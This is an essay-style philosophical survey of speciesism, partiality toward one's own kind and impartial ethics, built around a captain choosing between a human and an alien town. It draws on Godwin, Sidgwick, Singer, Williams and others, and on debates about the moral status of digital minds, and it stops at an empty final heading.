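# Partiality toward one's own kind and moral concern for other possible minds

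## What does it mean to favour one's own kind?

Partiality toward one's own kind means giving extra weight to beings because they belong to one's own group. The group may be a species, a line of descent, a culture, or everyone who cares about the same things. Moral philosophers have long argued over partiality toward friends and family. Partiality toward larger groups is a harder question, because the beings outside them may include animals, extraterrestrials, humanity's altered descendants and artificial minds. Can anyone justify putting their own kind first? Can a person who does so still value a world with many kinds?

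Suppose a human captain has a cargo of medicine and time to reach only one of two towns. The medicine would add a total of 10 years of healthy life in a human town, or 25 in a town of another intelligent species, whose members think, plan and suffer much as humans do. Neither town has a prior claim to the cargo. If the captain counts every healthy year equally, they will sail to the other species' town. The captain shows partiality if they instead sail to the human town because its people are human.

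### Partiality, impartiality and whose reason it is

Lange, in *The Ethics of Partiality*, describes partiality as special concern for oneself and for people with whom one has a special personal relationship. Children, spouses and friends are the standard cases. Lange's list of people to whom one might owe special duties also includes colleagues, compatriots and members of the same species. Including the whole species stretches the idea of a personal relationship a long way, since nobody has met more than a tiny fraction of its members.

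Impartiality, in the moral sense, means giving equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) also describes a formal sense, taken from the philosopher Bernard Gert. On Gert's definition, a person is impartial in a certain respect and toward a certain group if they act the same way regardless of which members of the group gain or lose. So it makes little sense to ask whether the captain is impartial without saying in what respect and toward whom. A captain who would serve any human port, rich or poor, on the same terms is impartial among humans and may still be partial between humans and aliens.

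Much of the argument depends on the distinction between agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons. An agent-relative reason refers back to the person who has it ("she is my daughter"), while an agent-neutral reason does not ("she is in pain"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates the difference with a phone call that would cheer up a friend. If the reason to call is that someone will be happier, it is agent-neutral, and there is just as much reason to call a stranger who would enjoy it as much. If it matters that the person is the caller's own friend, the reason is agent-relative, and other people might not have it.

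Now put the captain's reason into both forms:

- Agent-neutral: if an act will benefit humans, everyone has special reason to do it.
- Agent-relative: if an act will benefit members of the agent's own species, the agent has special reason to do it.

A human captain should favour the human town under either principle, which makes the two easy to confuse. An alien captain should still favour the human town under the agent-neutral principle, but should favour the alien town under the agent-relative one. Only the agent-relative principle is partial in the strict sense. The agent-neutral principle is a claim about how much humans matter, and if it is true, aliens ought to accept it too.

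Claims of that sort are about moral status. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that there is a reason not to hurt it even when nobody else would be affected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, the reasons that come with moral status bind every moral agent, an intelligent Martian as much as a human. A father therefore shares with the Martian a reason not to kill his child, which comes from the child's moral status, but he also has at least one reason the Martian lacks, because he is the child's father.

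Some philosophers have tried to base the strong protection that humans enjoy on their shared membership of the species. The encyclopedia's objection is that this gives no account of moral status, because a Martian, who belongs to another species, would have no such reason to spare a human infant. That seems right, and it shows that partiality can explain why humans should do more for humans but not why anyone else should.

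### Speciesism

Richard Ryder, then a clinical psychologist in Oxford, coined "speciesism", the best-known name for favouring one's own species, in 1970. He was a critic of the practice and meant the word to echo "racism". He used it in a 400-word leaflet that he passed around the city (Hopster, *Science and Speciesism*, 2022). Peter Singer, a graduate student in philosophy, contacted him a few months later and popularised the word in *Animal Liberation* (1975), where he defined it as "a prejudice or attitude of bias" in favour of the interests of one's own species and against those of other species.

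*Wszystkie zwierzęta są równe* (Singer, 2023), a Polish translation from the revised book, narrows the earlier definition by specifying that the bias must rest on species membership alone. It also broadens the definition by adding a secondary form, in which people care more about one animal species than another, as when they put dogs before pigs with similar interests.

Singer asks for equal consideration, which can lead to very different treatment. Concern for children means teaching them to read, while concern for pigs may mean only leaving them with other pigs, enough food and room to roam. Many defenders of the principle also hold that an adult human usually loses more by dying than a bird does, so someone who saves the human need not be a speciesist. A given amount of pain, however, counts the same in a human, a dog, an alien or a robot that can feel it, according to Ryder's *Speciesism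 and Painism* (2023).

Speciesism, in the descriptive sense, is giving beings more or less moral weight because of their species. Hopster notes that some ethicists use the word this way and treat whether speciesism is wrong as a separate question, while others define it as wrong. Bernard Williams, the best-known philosopher to defend a preference for humans, was content to call that preference a prejudice. The descriptive sense is more useful here. If "speciesism" already means an unjustified bias, there is no point in asking whether it can be justified, and a defender of the practice only has to find another name for it.

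Favouring members of one's own kind is partiality toward that kind only if one favours them because they belong to it. Jaquet (2024), in *Indirect Defenses of Speciesism Make No Sense*, imagines a planet with two races of aliens, the hairy, who are all happy, and the bald, who are all wretched. Rick, who is bald, believes that the interests of the sad count for more. He knows that the bald are the sad ones, so he gives them preferential treatment. Jaquet thinks Rick is not a racist, because the aliens' sadness causes his preference and their baldness only coincides with it. By the same test, a captain who always sails to the sicker town shows no partiality toward humans when that town happens to be the human one.

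### Four readings of "own kind"

Speciesism concerns species, but people who want their own kind to survive and flourish may have something else in mind.

Biological species seems to be the firmest reading of "one's own kind", but biologists can classify a creature by whom it can mate with, its ancestry, or its DNA, and these tests can disagree.

A *line of descent* includes ancestors and descendants, whatever the descendants turn into. The encyclopedia entry on moral status extends the philosopher Jeff McMahan's thought experiment about Superchimps, chimpanzees with enhanced minds, to a case where gene therapy and interbreeding eventually make them a separate species. An ordinary chimpanzee that cared about its line of descent would still count its Superchimp grandchildren, although concern for its species would exclude them.

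*Culture* means a shared upbringing, language and way of life. It is narrower than humanity, since most humans belong to other cultures, but it can also be wider. Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka's political theory of animal rights, which Hopster summarises, treats domestic animals as fellow citizens of a mixed society and wild animals as sovereign over their own territories. They base these distinctions on membership of a society, and species matters only indirectly. A culture could admit outsiders in a similar way.

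On the *shared values* reading, one's own kind are those who care about the same things one does, whatever their bodies or histories. This reading comes in degrees, because two beings may agree about music but not about mercy. It also invites a confusion like the one about Rick. Someone who favours kind beings because kindness is good has an agent-neutral reason, which any agent could share. Favouring them is partial only when the reason is that they share one's own values.

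A woman born to human parents might be raised in the alien town and come to care about what its people care about, while an alien might grow up in the human town and hold its values. A captain who goes by species or descent would put the woman first, and one who goes by culture or values would put the alien first. Both captains could sincerely say that they look after their own. These two cases don't separate species from descent or culture from values, but the last two rows of the table do.

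| Who is it? | Same species? | Same descent? | Same culture? | Same values? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human whom aliens brought up, with alien values | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Alien whom humans brought up, with human values | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Great-grandchild with altered genes, at home in the town, who cannot have children with other humans | By birth, yes; by mating, no | Yes | Yes | Yes |
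| Human who keeps the town's language and customs but cares for nothing it cares for | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

An argument for favouring one's own kind in one sense of "kind" does not justify favouring it in another. Gratitude to the people who raised you might be a reason to favour your culture, but it would not be a reason to favour strangers who share your DNA.

### May, must, and how much

Suppose the human captain sails to the alien town. If favouring humans is permissible but not required, the captain has done nothing wrong. If it is a duty, the captain has wronged the people of the human town, who can complain that a fellow human owed them more.

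Lange sorts views on partiality by whether they accept permissions to favour one's own, duties to do so, both or neither. Shelly Kagan has made the most forceful case for accepting neither. Some philosophers accept only permissions, such as Samuel Scheffler's "agent-centred prerogative", which allows people to give their own concerns more weight than an impartial view would. Others accept only duties. Lange thinks most people believe in both. For example, people may spend the evening playing the drums when they could be doing something better, but they must look after their children. Ordinary opinion about friends and families doesn't settle whether favouring one's own species is more like the permission to play the drums or the duty to look after a child.

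How much weight partiality adds is a separate question from whether it is optional. Someone who gives their own kind extra weight can still care a good deal about everyone else. Giving others no weight is far more extreme, and an argument for giving one's own kind extra weight does not support it. Lange describes a similar reply to the complaint that special relationships are unfair to outsiders, which is that a person who acquires a special duty owes more to an intimate but need not owe anyone else less. The reply is sound, but outsiders can still lose out when there is not enough for everyone. The captain has only one cargo, and if he owes the human town more, the alien town may go without medicine even though its claim is just as strong as before.

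### A simple model

A formula makes the difference between weights easier to see:

value = w × (good of own kind) + (good of others)

The number w is the weight an agent gives to their own kind relative to others, so an agent with w = 1 is impartial. For the human captain, the human town is worth 10w and the alien town 25. The alien town is worth more at w = 1 (25 against 10) and at w = 2 (25 against 20), but the human town is worth more at w = 3 (30 against 25). The two are equal at w = 25 ÷ 10 = 2.5, and the captain's choice changes there.

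Lange considers it permissible to give an old friend 2 units of happiness rather than give a stranger 5, which again requires a weight of at least 2.5 on the friend's happiness. Lange also permits taking 1 unit for oneself rather than giving a stranger 5, which requires a weight of at least 5. People apparently allow themselves more partiality the closer the beneficiary is to them, which suggests that the weight for a whole species should be fairly small, if it exceeds 1 at all.

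A permission to favour one's own kind sets a maximum for w, and a duty to do so sets a minimum. If the captain may use any weight from 1 to 3, either town is permissible. If the maximum is 2, the captain must go to the alien town. If the captain has a duty to use a weight of at least 3, the captain must go to the human town.

Others still count for something at any finite w. Even at w = 1,000, a chance to give the aliens 25 healthy years without any loss to humans is worth 25, so the captain has reason to take it. Someone who gave others no weight would see no gain in it. Hostility would mean giving the aliens a negative weight, so that their losses counted as gains.

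Two other things must stay out of w. If humans would benefit more from the medicine, that belongs in the figure for their good. If humans have higher moral status, that calls for a separate multiplier, which an alien captain should use too. The figures also assume a common scale for well-being, which is hard to establish across species. If the aliens could gain anywhere from 5 to 50 years, the flip point could be anywhere from 0.5 to 5, and at the low end even an impartial captain would choose the human town.

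The formula also leaves out much of what people care about in such cases, including fairness. If half the cargo did half the good in each town, splitting it would be worth 5w + 12.5, which is always midway between the values of the two undivided options. So the formula never favours splitting the cargo, though a decent captain might choose to do so.

The formula also ignores rights. Suppose the aliens had bought the medicine and the captain was only carrying it. The calculation would not change, so a captain with w = 3 would unload it in the human town, which would be theft. On the usual account, it is normally wrong to kill a being with full moral status, the highest degree of moral status, to save several others. But if all the deaths are equally bad, the formula favours killing one person to save two when w = 1, and killing two aliens to save one human when w = 2.5.

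Consent doesn't change the formula's result either. The result is the same whether the aliens offered their medicine to the human town or someone seized it after they refused. The formula also treats failing to give the aliens 25 healthy years the same as taking away 25 that they already had, though most people think harming is harder to justify than declining to help. Partiality may affect when harm is justified. Lange notes that it might sometimes be permissible to harm someone to help a sister in great need, when doing so for a stranger would be wrong. Whether species membership could ever have that effect depends on constraints, which are rules against doing certain things to others even when the result would be better, and no choice of w can add such rules to the formula.

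## What does impartial ethics ask of us toward other minds?

An impartial captain sails to the alien town, because 25 healthy years count for more than 10, no matter whose they are. The best-known argument that people ought to choose this way concerns a father and a stranger, so it isn't obvious how far it applies to a species.

### Godwin's fire

In *Political Justice* (1793), William Godwin imagined a palace fire from which only one of two people can be rescued. One is Archbishop Fénelon, who is about to write *Telemachus*, a book that Godwin believed had cured thousands of readers of error and vice. The other is Fénelon's valet. Godwin thought the rescuer should save Fénelon, even if the valet were the rescuer's own brother or father. "What magic is there in the pronoun 'my'", he asked, that could overturn an impartial verdict? In another version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's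 *William Godwin* retells, the servant is a chambermaid who turns out to be the rescuer's mother. Godwin made no exception for one's own life either, and thought the valet, given the choice, ought to have died in Fénelon's place.

Many readers will object that a son owes his father something for years of care. Godwin replied that a kindness deserves gratitude because it shows a good character, and that character is just as good when someone else receives the kindness. He added that two people with different benefactors cannot both be right to prefer their own, because neither benefactor can be both better and worse than the other.

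That last step works only if preferring someone means judging them better. Two sons would contradict each other if each claimed that his own father was the better man. But the valet's son may admit that the archbishop is worth more to the world and still think that being the valet's son gives him a reason to save the valet that nobody else has. Likewise, a human captain and an alien captain who each sail home need not disagree about anything. Godwin has a good argument against people who think their own kind is better because it is theirs, but it does not rule out agent-relative reasons.

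Godwin also combines two reasons for saving Fénelon over the valet. The first is that Fénelon's book will help thousands of people, which would matter to anyone who cares about the general good. The second is that Fénelon has higher faculties than the valet and can enjoy a more refined happiness, as a human can compared with a beast. The encyclopedia concludes that Godwin's position looks more like perfectionism, which values excellence (in his case truth and wisdom), than like utilitarianism, which values total well-being. If higher faculties justify priority, then we should rescue a visitor whose mind surpassed Fénelon's as far as his surpassed a dog's before we rescue Fénelon.

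Impartiality does not guarantee that everyone has equal worth, and Cottingham, in *The ethical credentials of partiality*, uses this point against impartial ethics as a whole. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that, from an impersonal standpoint, everyone's life matters and nobody is more important than anyone else. Cottingham imagines Gerard, a talentless football hooligan who lives for beer and kicking heads, and asks why a detached spectator should think the world any poorer when he dies. Perhaps nothing matters much to such a spectator. If the spectator does have a standard that places humans above oysters, it will probably also place a concert pianist above Gerard. Cottingham is right that detachment alone won't produce equality, so an impartialist also has to say what one should be impartial between.

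### The point of view of the universe

In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick (1907) was impartial between goods rather than between people, so one person's enjoyment counts for exactly as much as an equal enjoyment of anyone else's. His argument starts with a single life. A sensible person may prefer a pleasure today to a greater one next year because next year is uncertain, but not merely because today comes first, since a person's good on the whole is made up of the goods of many moments, all of which count equally.

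Sidgwick builds the idea of universal good out of the goods of all individuals. He finds it self-evident that nobody's good matters more than anyone else's equal good "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". It also seems evident to him that a rational being should aim at good generally, not just at a part of it. He infers that each of us should care about another's good as much as our own, unless the other's good is smaller, harder to know or harder to bring about.

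Nothing in this argument refers to humans. Like the earlier utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and J. S. Mill, Sidgwick counted animals, and he thought it "arbitrary and unreasonable" to leave out the pleasure of any sentient being. He also rejected the idea that an organism's welfare consists in preserving itself or its race. He would see no value in human organisms existing for ever unless their conscious lives were worth having. His view therefore supports wanting good human lives, and good alien lives equally, but not wanting the species to survive for its own sake.

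If an egoist says that his own happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, Sidgwick can point out that other people's equal happiness must be just as good. But if the egoist says only that his own happiness is what *he* ought to pursue, Sidgwick admits that no argument will move the egoist to a different first principle. Applied to species, Sidgwick's argument bears on the agent-neutral claim that humans matter more, but not on the agent-relative claim that humans ought to put humans first.

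### Singer's escalator

Singer (1981), in *The Expanding Circle*, argues that people have always lived in groups, and that group life requires them to defend their conduct to one another. Others will not accept "It was good for me" as a defence, because an acceptable defence has to treat the speaker's interests as no more important than anyone else's similar interests.

At first, people justify their conduct only to their own tribe, whose members can agree to rob strangers. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator that a person might step onto to travel a few metres and then find difficult to leave before the end. Once people accept that their own interests don't count for more just because they are theirs, it becomes awkward to insist that their group's interests do. Plato told the Greeks not to enslave other Greeks but let them go on enslaving everyone else. In 1790 France stopped confiscating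 the property of foreigners who died there, soon limited the reform to citizens of countries that did the same for the French, and dropped the limit in 1819. Singer expects rational, social beings even in a remote galaxy to move gradually toward impartiality, and he later objected in a similar spirit to Williams's preference for humans.

These examples show that people have often widened their circles of concern, but not that reason obliges them to. A partialist can offer the rule "everyone may put their own species first". This rule survives public debate, and a human could state it to an alien without embarrassment. Singer would ask why anyone should accept it. If the rule makes life better for all concerned, then its justification rests on equal consideration of interests. If it expresses somebody's preference, it should weigh no more than other people's preferences. If it is simply true,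 its defender must explain what sort of fact makes it true, and in 1981 Singer thought nobody had given a plausible account of such facts.

The third part of this reply is weaker now, because Singer writes in the preface to the 2011 edition that he would now be more open to objective truth in ethics. If there are objective truths about what we have reason to do, one of them might be that we have special reason to look after our own. Singer says that equal consideration needs no such truths, because it relies only on our having interests and being rational enough to take a broader view. But being able to take that view doesn't oblige us to act on it, and he concedes that a person can reason impartially in public and live selfishly in private without inconsistency.

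### How much partiality comes back?

Acting on the broader view would require large sacrifices. Singer thinks people must give to famine victims until their own families lose about as much as the recipients gain. Godwin held that nobody has the right to spend a shilling on a whim. Yet impartialists do not usually tell parents to treat their children like strangers, and Sidgwick explained why they shouldn't.

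People generally know their own needs better than other people's, and they work harder when they stand to gain. Most can love only a few others, and if they tried to love everyone, they would be left with what Aristotle called "a watery kindness". Love is among the greatest pleasures, and it makes help more useful, since we study the needs of those we love. Sidgwick's contemporaries considered families the best known way of raising children. People also come to rely on help from their relatives and suffer when it does not arrive. Finally, hardly anyone can do much good to more than a few people.

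Godwin accepted, more grudgingly, that as society then stood a man should ordinarily provide for his wife and children first, but he thought urgent cases would constantly override this. He softened after the cleric Samuel Parr attacked him. According to Singer, Godwin conceded that we would hardly blame a man who saved his father from the fire, because the love that moved him leads to many good actions. Godwin still thought saving Fénelon would be better. On this view, a good person can do the worse thing, and a society might be wise to encourage the feelings that lead to it.

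Most of these reasons are much weaker for a species than for a family. The one about knowledge holds up best. Suppose the captain thinks there is only a 40% chance that the medicine will work on aliens. The alien town can then expect 0.4 × 25 = 10 healthy years, the same as the human town. Below 40%, an impartial captain would sail to the humans. An onlooker might mistake this discount for partiality with w = 2.5, but it would disappear once an alien doctor confirmed the dose. Knowledge also doesn't follow species boundaries very closely, since a farmer may understand his dogs better than he understands people on another continent.

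Affection is a weaker basis for partiality toward humans. Nobody loves eight billion people, and what most of us feel for humanity as a whole is closer to the watery kindness than to the love Sidgwick defended. The few whom a person does love may include a dog or, in the captain's world, an alien. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) note in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that if AI systems with moral status worked beside us as advisers and assistants, we might have closer ties to them than to human strangers on the other side of the world.

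Dividing the labour also has some merit, since humans would look after humans, aliens would look after aliens, and everybody would have somebody responsible for them. This might work fairly well between two peoples of equal means. But it does nothing for pigs, which have no government or doctors of their own, or for any mind that lives in another species' power. These beings would most need the captain to be impartial.

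An impartial captain would also count the disappointment of the people in the human town, who may be hurt that a fellow human passed them by. But their hurt would have to be as bad as losing 15 healthy years to change the captain's mind, and they would expect less if captains regularly went where the need was greatest.

Perhaps people would also plan less carefully for a future they did not think of as theirs. If so, an impartialist could encourage some attachment to humanity, as long as everyone affected gained from it on balance. An indirect argument can support no more than this. Once the captain knows the figures, it cannot justify taking the smaller benefit because the recipients are human. Impartialists can accommodate much of family life, but very little concern for a species as such.

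### Who counts?

Setting w at 1 determines how the captain weighs the beings in the sum, but not which beings belong in it. Sidgwick and Singer include every being that can feel pleasure or pain, a capacity philosophers often call sentience. Kant and his followers base inclusion on rationality, especially the ability to think about our duties to one another. A third approach uses a less demanding standard of agency and includes any being with desires that the world can fulfil or frustrate.

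These criteria usually occur together in adult humans, so it takes unusual cases to separate them. In an interview that Qureshi recorded in December 2025 and published with Wiblin, the Oxford moral philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues that consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be a creature, may be neither sufficient nor necessary for moral status.

Mogensen argues against sufficiency using an example from the philosopher Andrew Lee. A creature fixed to the sea floor occasionally has an impression of faint brightness, and no other experience. It never thinks, wants anything or feels good or bad. Mogensen is inclined to think that what happens to this creature matters no more than what happens to an otherwise identical neighbour with no experience at all, and it is hard to see what one could do for the creature's sake.

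The philosopher David Chalmers imagines "philosophical Vulcans", who are conscious and have sophisticated intellectual and moral aims but never feel pleasure, pain or any emotion. It would surely be wrong to kill millions of them to give a hamster a treat. If so, a being can matter morally without sentience, the capacity to feel good or bad. Because the Vulcans are conscious, the case doesn't show that a being could matter without consciousness.

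Mogensen bases that claim on desire. A being with desires can arguably do well or badly, depending on whether it gets what it wants, and desire may not require experience. One might object that real wanting involves emotion, and that a thermostat only behaves as if it wanted the room warmer. Mogensen thinks there is some reason to believe emotions could also occur without consciousness. This is the least secure part of his case, since it depends on disputed accounts of both desire and emotion.

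Mogensen also suggests that autonomy might be enough for moral standing. An autonomous being can reflect on its desires and direct its life accordingly, like a dieter who wants cake but wishes they didn't. We might have a duty not to interfere with such a being even if nothing could benefit or harm it. But he suspects that autonomy may require consciousness, because a rational agent's beliefs need some justification, which may come from experience.

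| Being | Can feel pleasure or pain? | Has desires? | Can reflect on its goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human adult | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human infant | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hamster | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sea-floor creature | No | No | No |
| Philosophical Vulcan | No | Yes | Yes |
| Machine that pursues goals without experience | No | Disputed | Disputed |

None of the columns is about species, but the choice among them greatly affects which species an impartial captain will help. A test based only on feeling excludes the Vulcans, and a strict test of rationality excludes infants and hamsters. It seems better to treat each as one way of mattering than to insist on a single test, though different kinds of beings may then be owed different things. If an autonomous being has no welfare, medicine cannot benefit it, and it adds nothing to the captain's total. It still has a claim to be left alone,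 which is one of the things the formula leaves out.

An impartialist who is unsure whether a being counts might multiply its good by the probability that it does. If there were a 10% chance that the aliens had moral status, the medicine would be worth 2.5 years in their town, and the captain would go to the human one. The method is crude, and one of Mogensen's examples suggests that it may sometimes make no sense. A man in a cabin sees a distant shape on the mountainside each morning and thinks, "It's one of those again." The shapes have always been deer. One morning it is a robotic deer, and there may be no fact about whether it is "one of those", because he never settled what he meant. Mogensen explains that our concepts of our own experiences, such as "that horrible feeling", might be just as unsettled when we apply them to a very different kind of mind, in which case there would be no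 fact for the 10% to be a probability of.

### Minds that gain more

Suppose the captain hears of a third port, with a single inhabitant who would get 1,000 healthy years out of the same medicine. An impartial captain who only adds up benefits must take the medicine there, and must do the same with every later cargo for as long as the inhabitant keeps gaining more than anyone else. Robert Nozick invented such a being in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism, and called it a utility monster. It gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarians seem committed to sacrificing everyone to it.

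Sidgwick had already accepted the principle behind the example. In a footnote he says that if one person would get more happiness than another from the same resources, a utilitarian must give the resources to the first person, however unequal the result. He thought equal amounts of happiness mattered equally, but he did not think this entitled anyone to an equal share of the resources.

One might dismiss the monster as a fantasy, since human beings don't vary that much. Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could. They call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a "super-beneficiary", and they describe several ways in which one might come about:

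- *Cheaper lives.* Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month might keep ten digital minds going for a year. That is 120 months of life instead of one, so a person would need w above 120 to prefer the human, if the months were equally good.
- *Faster lives.* A mind on fast hardware might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Speed costs extra hardware, so this gain does not simply multiply the first.
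- *Happier lives.* A few moments in a fire can cost an animal all its future offspring, while no single meal can gain it nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures. A designer could leave out that imbalance.
- *Wants that are easier to satisfy.* A mind might desire only that there be at least fourteen stars. (Anyone who finds it absurd to create billions of such minds has a reason to doubt that satisfying desires is always good, rather than a reason to doubt impartiality.)

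Shulman and Bostrom also list rapid copying, which would let digital minds soon outnumber humans. A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that this confuses one being who outweighs us with many beings who do so together. The distinction matters because the second case is a problem well beyond utilitarianism. Giving everybody an equal share would limit Nozick's monster to one share, but a billion digital minds would still get a billion. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a basic income for all. If digital minds qualify and keep multiplying, an equal payment eventually falls below what a human needs to live on.

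An impartialist can reply that we have a duty to make people happy but no duty to create happy people, so nobody has to create super-beneficiaries. (The philosopher Derek Shiller disagrees, and argues that humanity should be willing to give way to minds with better lives.) A strict version of this reply has the awkward implication that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of people who do not exist yet. The reply also doesn't help once super-beneficiaries exist. Shulman and Bostrom say that a simple utilitarian would then have to transfer everything to them and let humanity perish, unless humans were still useful.

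Impartial rules could soften this conclusion. If humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, Shulman and Bostrom expect that societies would limit how many each person could have. Applying the same limits to digital minds would not be unfair. They also propose a compromise that gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. For someone who wants to maximize total well-being, this is about 99.99% as good as giving humans nothing. And because digital minds might create astronomical wealth, Shulman and Bostrom think it could be more than 90% as good for humans as having everything. The compromise appeals to people who are unsure of their moral theory or of winning, but a convinced utilitarian who was sure of winning would have no reason to leave humans the 0.01%.

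### Could some beings have a higher status than humans?

The inhabitant of the third port gets the medicine because it would do them more good, not because they count for more. Some philosophers think a being could also have a higher moral status than ours. Shelly Kagan, for example, would weight each interest by the status of the being who has it, and thinks status depends on psychological capacities that could exceed ours. Shulman and Bostrom call a being of superhuman status a "super-patient".

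In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Schwitzgebel (2026) shows that several familiar accounts of why humans matter seem to imply that other beings could matter more. On a hedonic view, humans matter more than frogs because their joys and sufferings are greater or richer, so a being with far greater ones might matter more than humans. If moral standing depends on rational capacities, a vastly more rational being might rank above us. Other accounts say human life is especially valuable because humans flourish through things like friendship, creative play and imaginative thought, and some future being might surpass us in all of these.

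The natural reply is that we don't treat one another this way. A moody person who feels everything intensely has no higher moral status than a placid one, and a logician or an unusually creative friend has no higher status than anyone else. Schwitzgebel therefore finds it plausible that everyone above some threshold has full and equal status. On this view, superhumans would far exceed the threshold but still be our equals.

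This reply is attractive, but it protects humans less than it seems to. The captain can accept that the inhabitant of the third port has the same status as everyone else and still find that 1,000 years are more than 10. Equal status rules out super-patients but not super-beneficiaries. Schwitzgebel makes a similar point about utilitarians, who may grant a mouse equal standing in principle but nearly always put the human first in practice.

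The threshold is also difficult to locate. If it depends on capacities and has to include people with severe cognitive disabilities, it will probably include some animals. The encyclopedia's objection about the Martian also applies to the claim that every human qualifies by belonging to humanity. A threshold that falls just below the least capable human and just above the most capable animal would be a suspicious coincidence. Shulman and Bostrom similarly doubt that human-sized minds happen to be the best size for producing well-being.

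Schwitzgebel leaves open two further possibilities. One is that a superhuman might have a capacity we cannot conceive of, just as a sea turtle cannot understand cryptocurrency, and that this capacity might confer a higher status. Someone who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter can rule this out. Those who believe that status has several grounds will find it harder to do so, because they have no clear reason to think that humans have them all. But a captain can do little with this idea, since by hypothesis nobody on board could tell which beings had the capacity.

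Other minds might also be hard to count. Schwitzgebel imagines a "fission-fusion monster" that can split into a hundred copies and later merge again. If everyone counts for one, it is unclear whether the monster counts as one or a hundred, and there may be no right answer. Giving each individual one share of a medicine would reward the monster for splitting on the day of the distribution. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who made voting copies of themselves might have to divide their vote among them, and we could divide the medicine the same way.

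### Are impartialists impartial?

People who profess impartiality may still neglect other minds. Longtermists hold that improving the far future is a moral priority, and many belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and counts impartiality among its principles. *Longtermist EA's Hidden Human Bias* (JKM, 2026) argues that these longtermists have quietly given humans a special status. They want humanity to survive, to stay in control and to build AI systems with human values. JKM thinks none of these is obviously a top priority from an impartial point of view. Humans might spread factory farming to other planets or create digital minds that suffer, and AI systems might manage the future better than we would. JKM would give the welfare of digital minds much more attention.

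In a reply to JKM, Nick Laing was happy to admit the bias and did not think it was hidden. He suggested that one school of thought should openly favour humans while another tried to be completely impartial. JKM was disappointed by this sort of answer, but found it plausible that longtermists could defend the same priorities impartially.

Mogensen accepts that the harm humans do to animals should make us less certain that human extinction would be bad, but he still thinks it would be very bad on balance. He points out that an asteroid large enough to kill all humans would also kill a great many animals, and that humans have turned against entrenched cruelties before, including slavery. A person who reasons this way may be mistaken about the facts without being partial toward humans.

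So a list of priorities is weak evidence of bias. A better test would be to ask longtermists to compare two futures of equal size, happiness and fairness, one full of humans and the other full of minds that had peacefully succeeded them. An impartial person has no reason to give up anything to get the human one. Many people would give up a good deal for it, which means they set w above 1 even if they call themselves impartial.

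## Is favouring one's own species a prejudice?

People who would give up a good deal for a human future may have no reason to offer except that the people in it would be human. Singer calls that a prejudice. Bernard Williams argued in *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture he gave at Princeton in October 2002, that favouring humans for this reason needs no apology. The Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu attacks the lecture at length. According to Grau (2016), who sides with Williams in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Savulescu also called it the most sophisticated defence of the view.

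### Important to whom?

Renaissance writers on human dignity thought that humans ranked high in the scheme of things. Luther thought humans were wretched, but he took their wretchedness to be a central concern of God's. Bertrand Russell, who dwelt on the tiny earth and the pitiless expanses around it, seemed to rank humans very low. Williams thinks they all shared an assumption, which is that humans have some definite place on a cosmic scale of importance. If there is no such scale, human activities can't score badly on it any more than they can score well, and Russell's gloom comes from a muddle. (The philosopher Frank Ramsey said that the size of the universe impressed him less than it did some of his friends, perhaps because he weighed 240 pounds.)

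Things can be important from somebody's point of view, and everyone who has discussed these questions so far is human. Someone who puts humans first therefore need only mean that humans matter more *to us*. A critic who takes them to mean that humans matter more, full stop, has misunderstood. Putting humans first in this sense is agent-relative, so an alien could make the same claim about its own species.

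Robert Nozick had suggested something similar in 1983, in a review of Tom Regan's *The Case for Animal Rights*. Perhaps, he wrote, it is legitimate for members of any species to give their fellows more weight than a neutral view would allow. Lions, if they were moral agents, could not then be faulted for putting other lions first. This is a milder form of species-relativism, the view that members of every species should put their own first. Nozick's version permits the preference but does not require it.

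### "It's a human being"

A critic may accept all this and still ask for a reason to favour humans. When a fire brigade hears that there are people in a burning building, it sends every engine it can without asking how intelligent they are. Williams thinks that "they're human" is a reason here, and that attempts to find a deeper one fail.

No other animal on earth has anything close to human language, literature and technology that builds up over centuries. But it is hard to see how this bears on whether we may eat other animals or spray insects. One reply is that the world is simply better for having culture in it. This again relies on a cosmic scale of value, and humans might not even rank highest on it, since the spread and variety of insects are among the most spectacular things evolution has produced. Another reply is that *we* prize culture. That is true, but Williams regards it as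 one more expression of the preference for what is human.

Singer would make personhood, rather than being human, the morally relevant property. By personhood he means self-awareness, rationality, a moral sense, autonomy or some mixture of these, and he would assess it individual by individual. Williams asks why these properties should be morally relevant if being human is not, since we value human beings as well as these properties.

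Singer holds that suffering is what ultimately matters. Utilitarians often imagine an ideal observer who knows about all the suffering in the world and takes it all equally seriously, and they use this figure to correct our lopsided sympathies. Williams thinks that being this observer, even for a few seconds, would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who really let the observer's view guide them would destroy the planet if they could.

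Singer and Savulescu both protest that Williams's objection applies only to negative utilitarianism, the view that we should minimise suffering and need not promote happiness. An observer who also took in the world's happiness would have a reason to leave the planet alone. Grau replies that Williams meant the objection more widely, because any observer who resembled a sane person would be in such torment that the extra pleasures would be little comfort. Grau may be right, but an impartial person does not have to feel everything they take into account. A nurse can decide which of forty patients to see first without feeling the pain of all forty. Williams argues convincingly that nobody can care equally about all suffering, but it does not follow that nobody should weigh it equally when deciding what to do.

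### Which side are you on?

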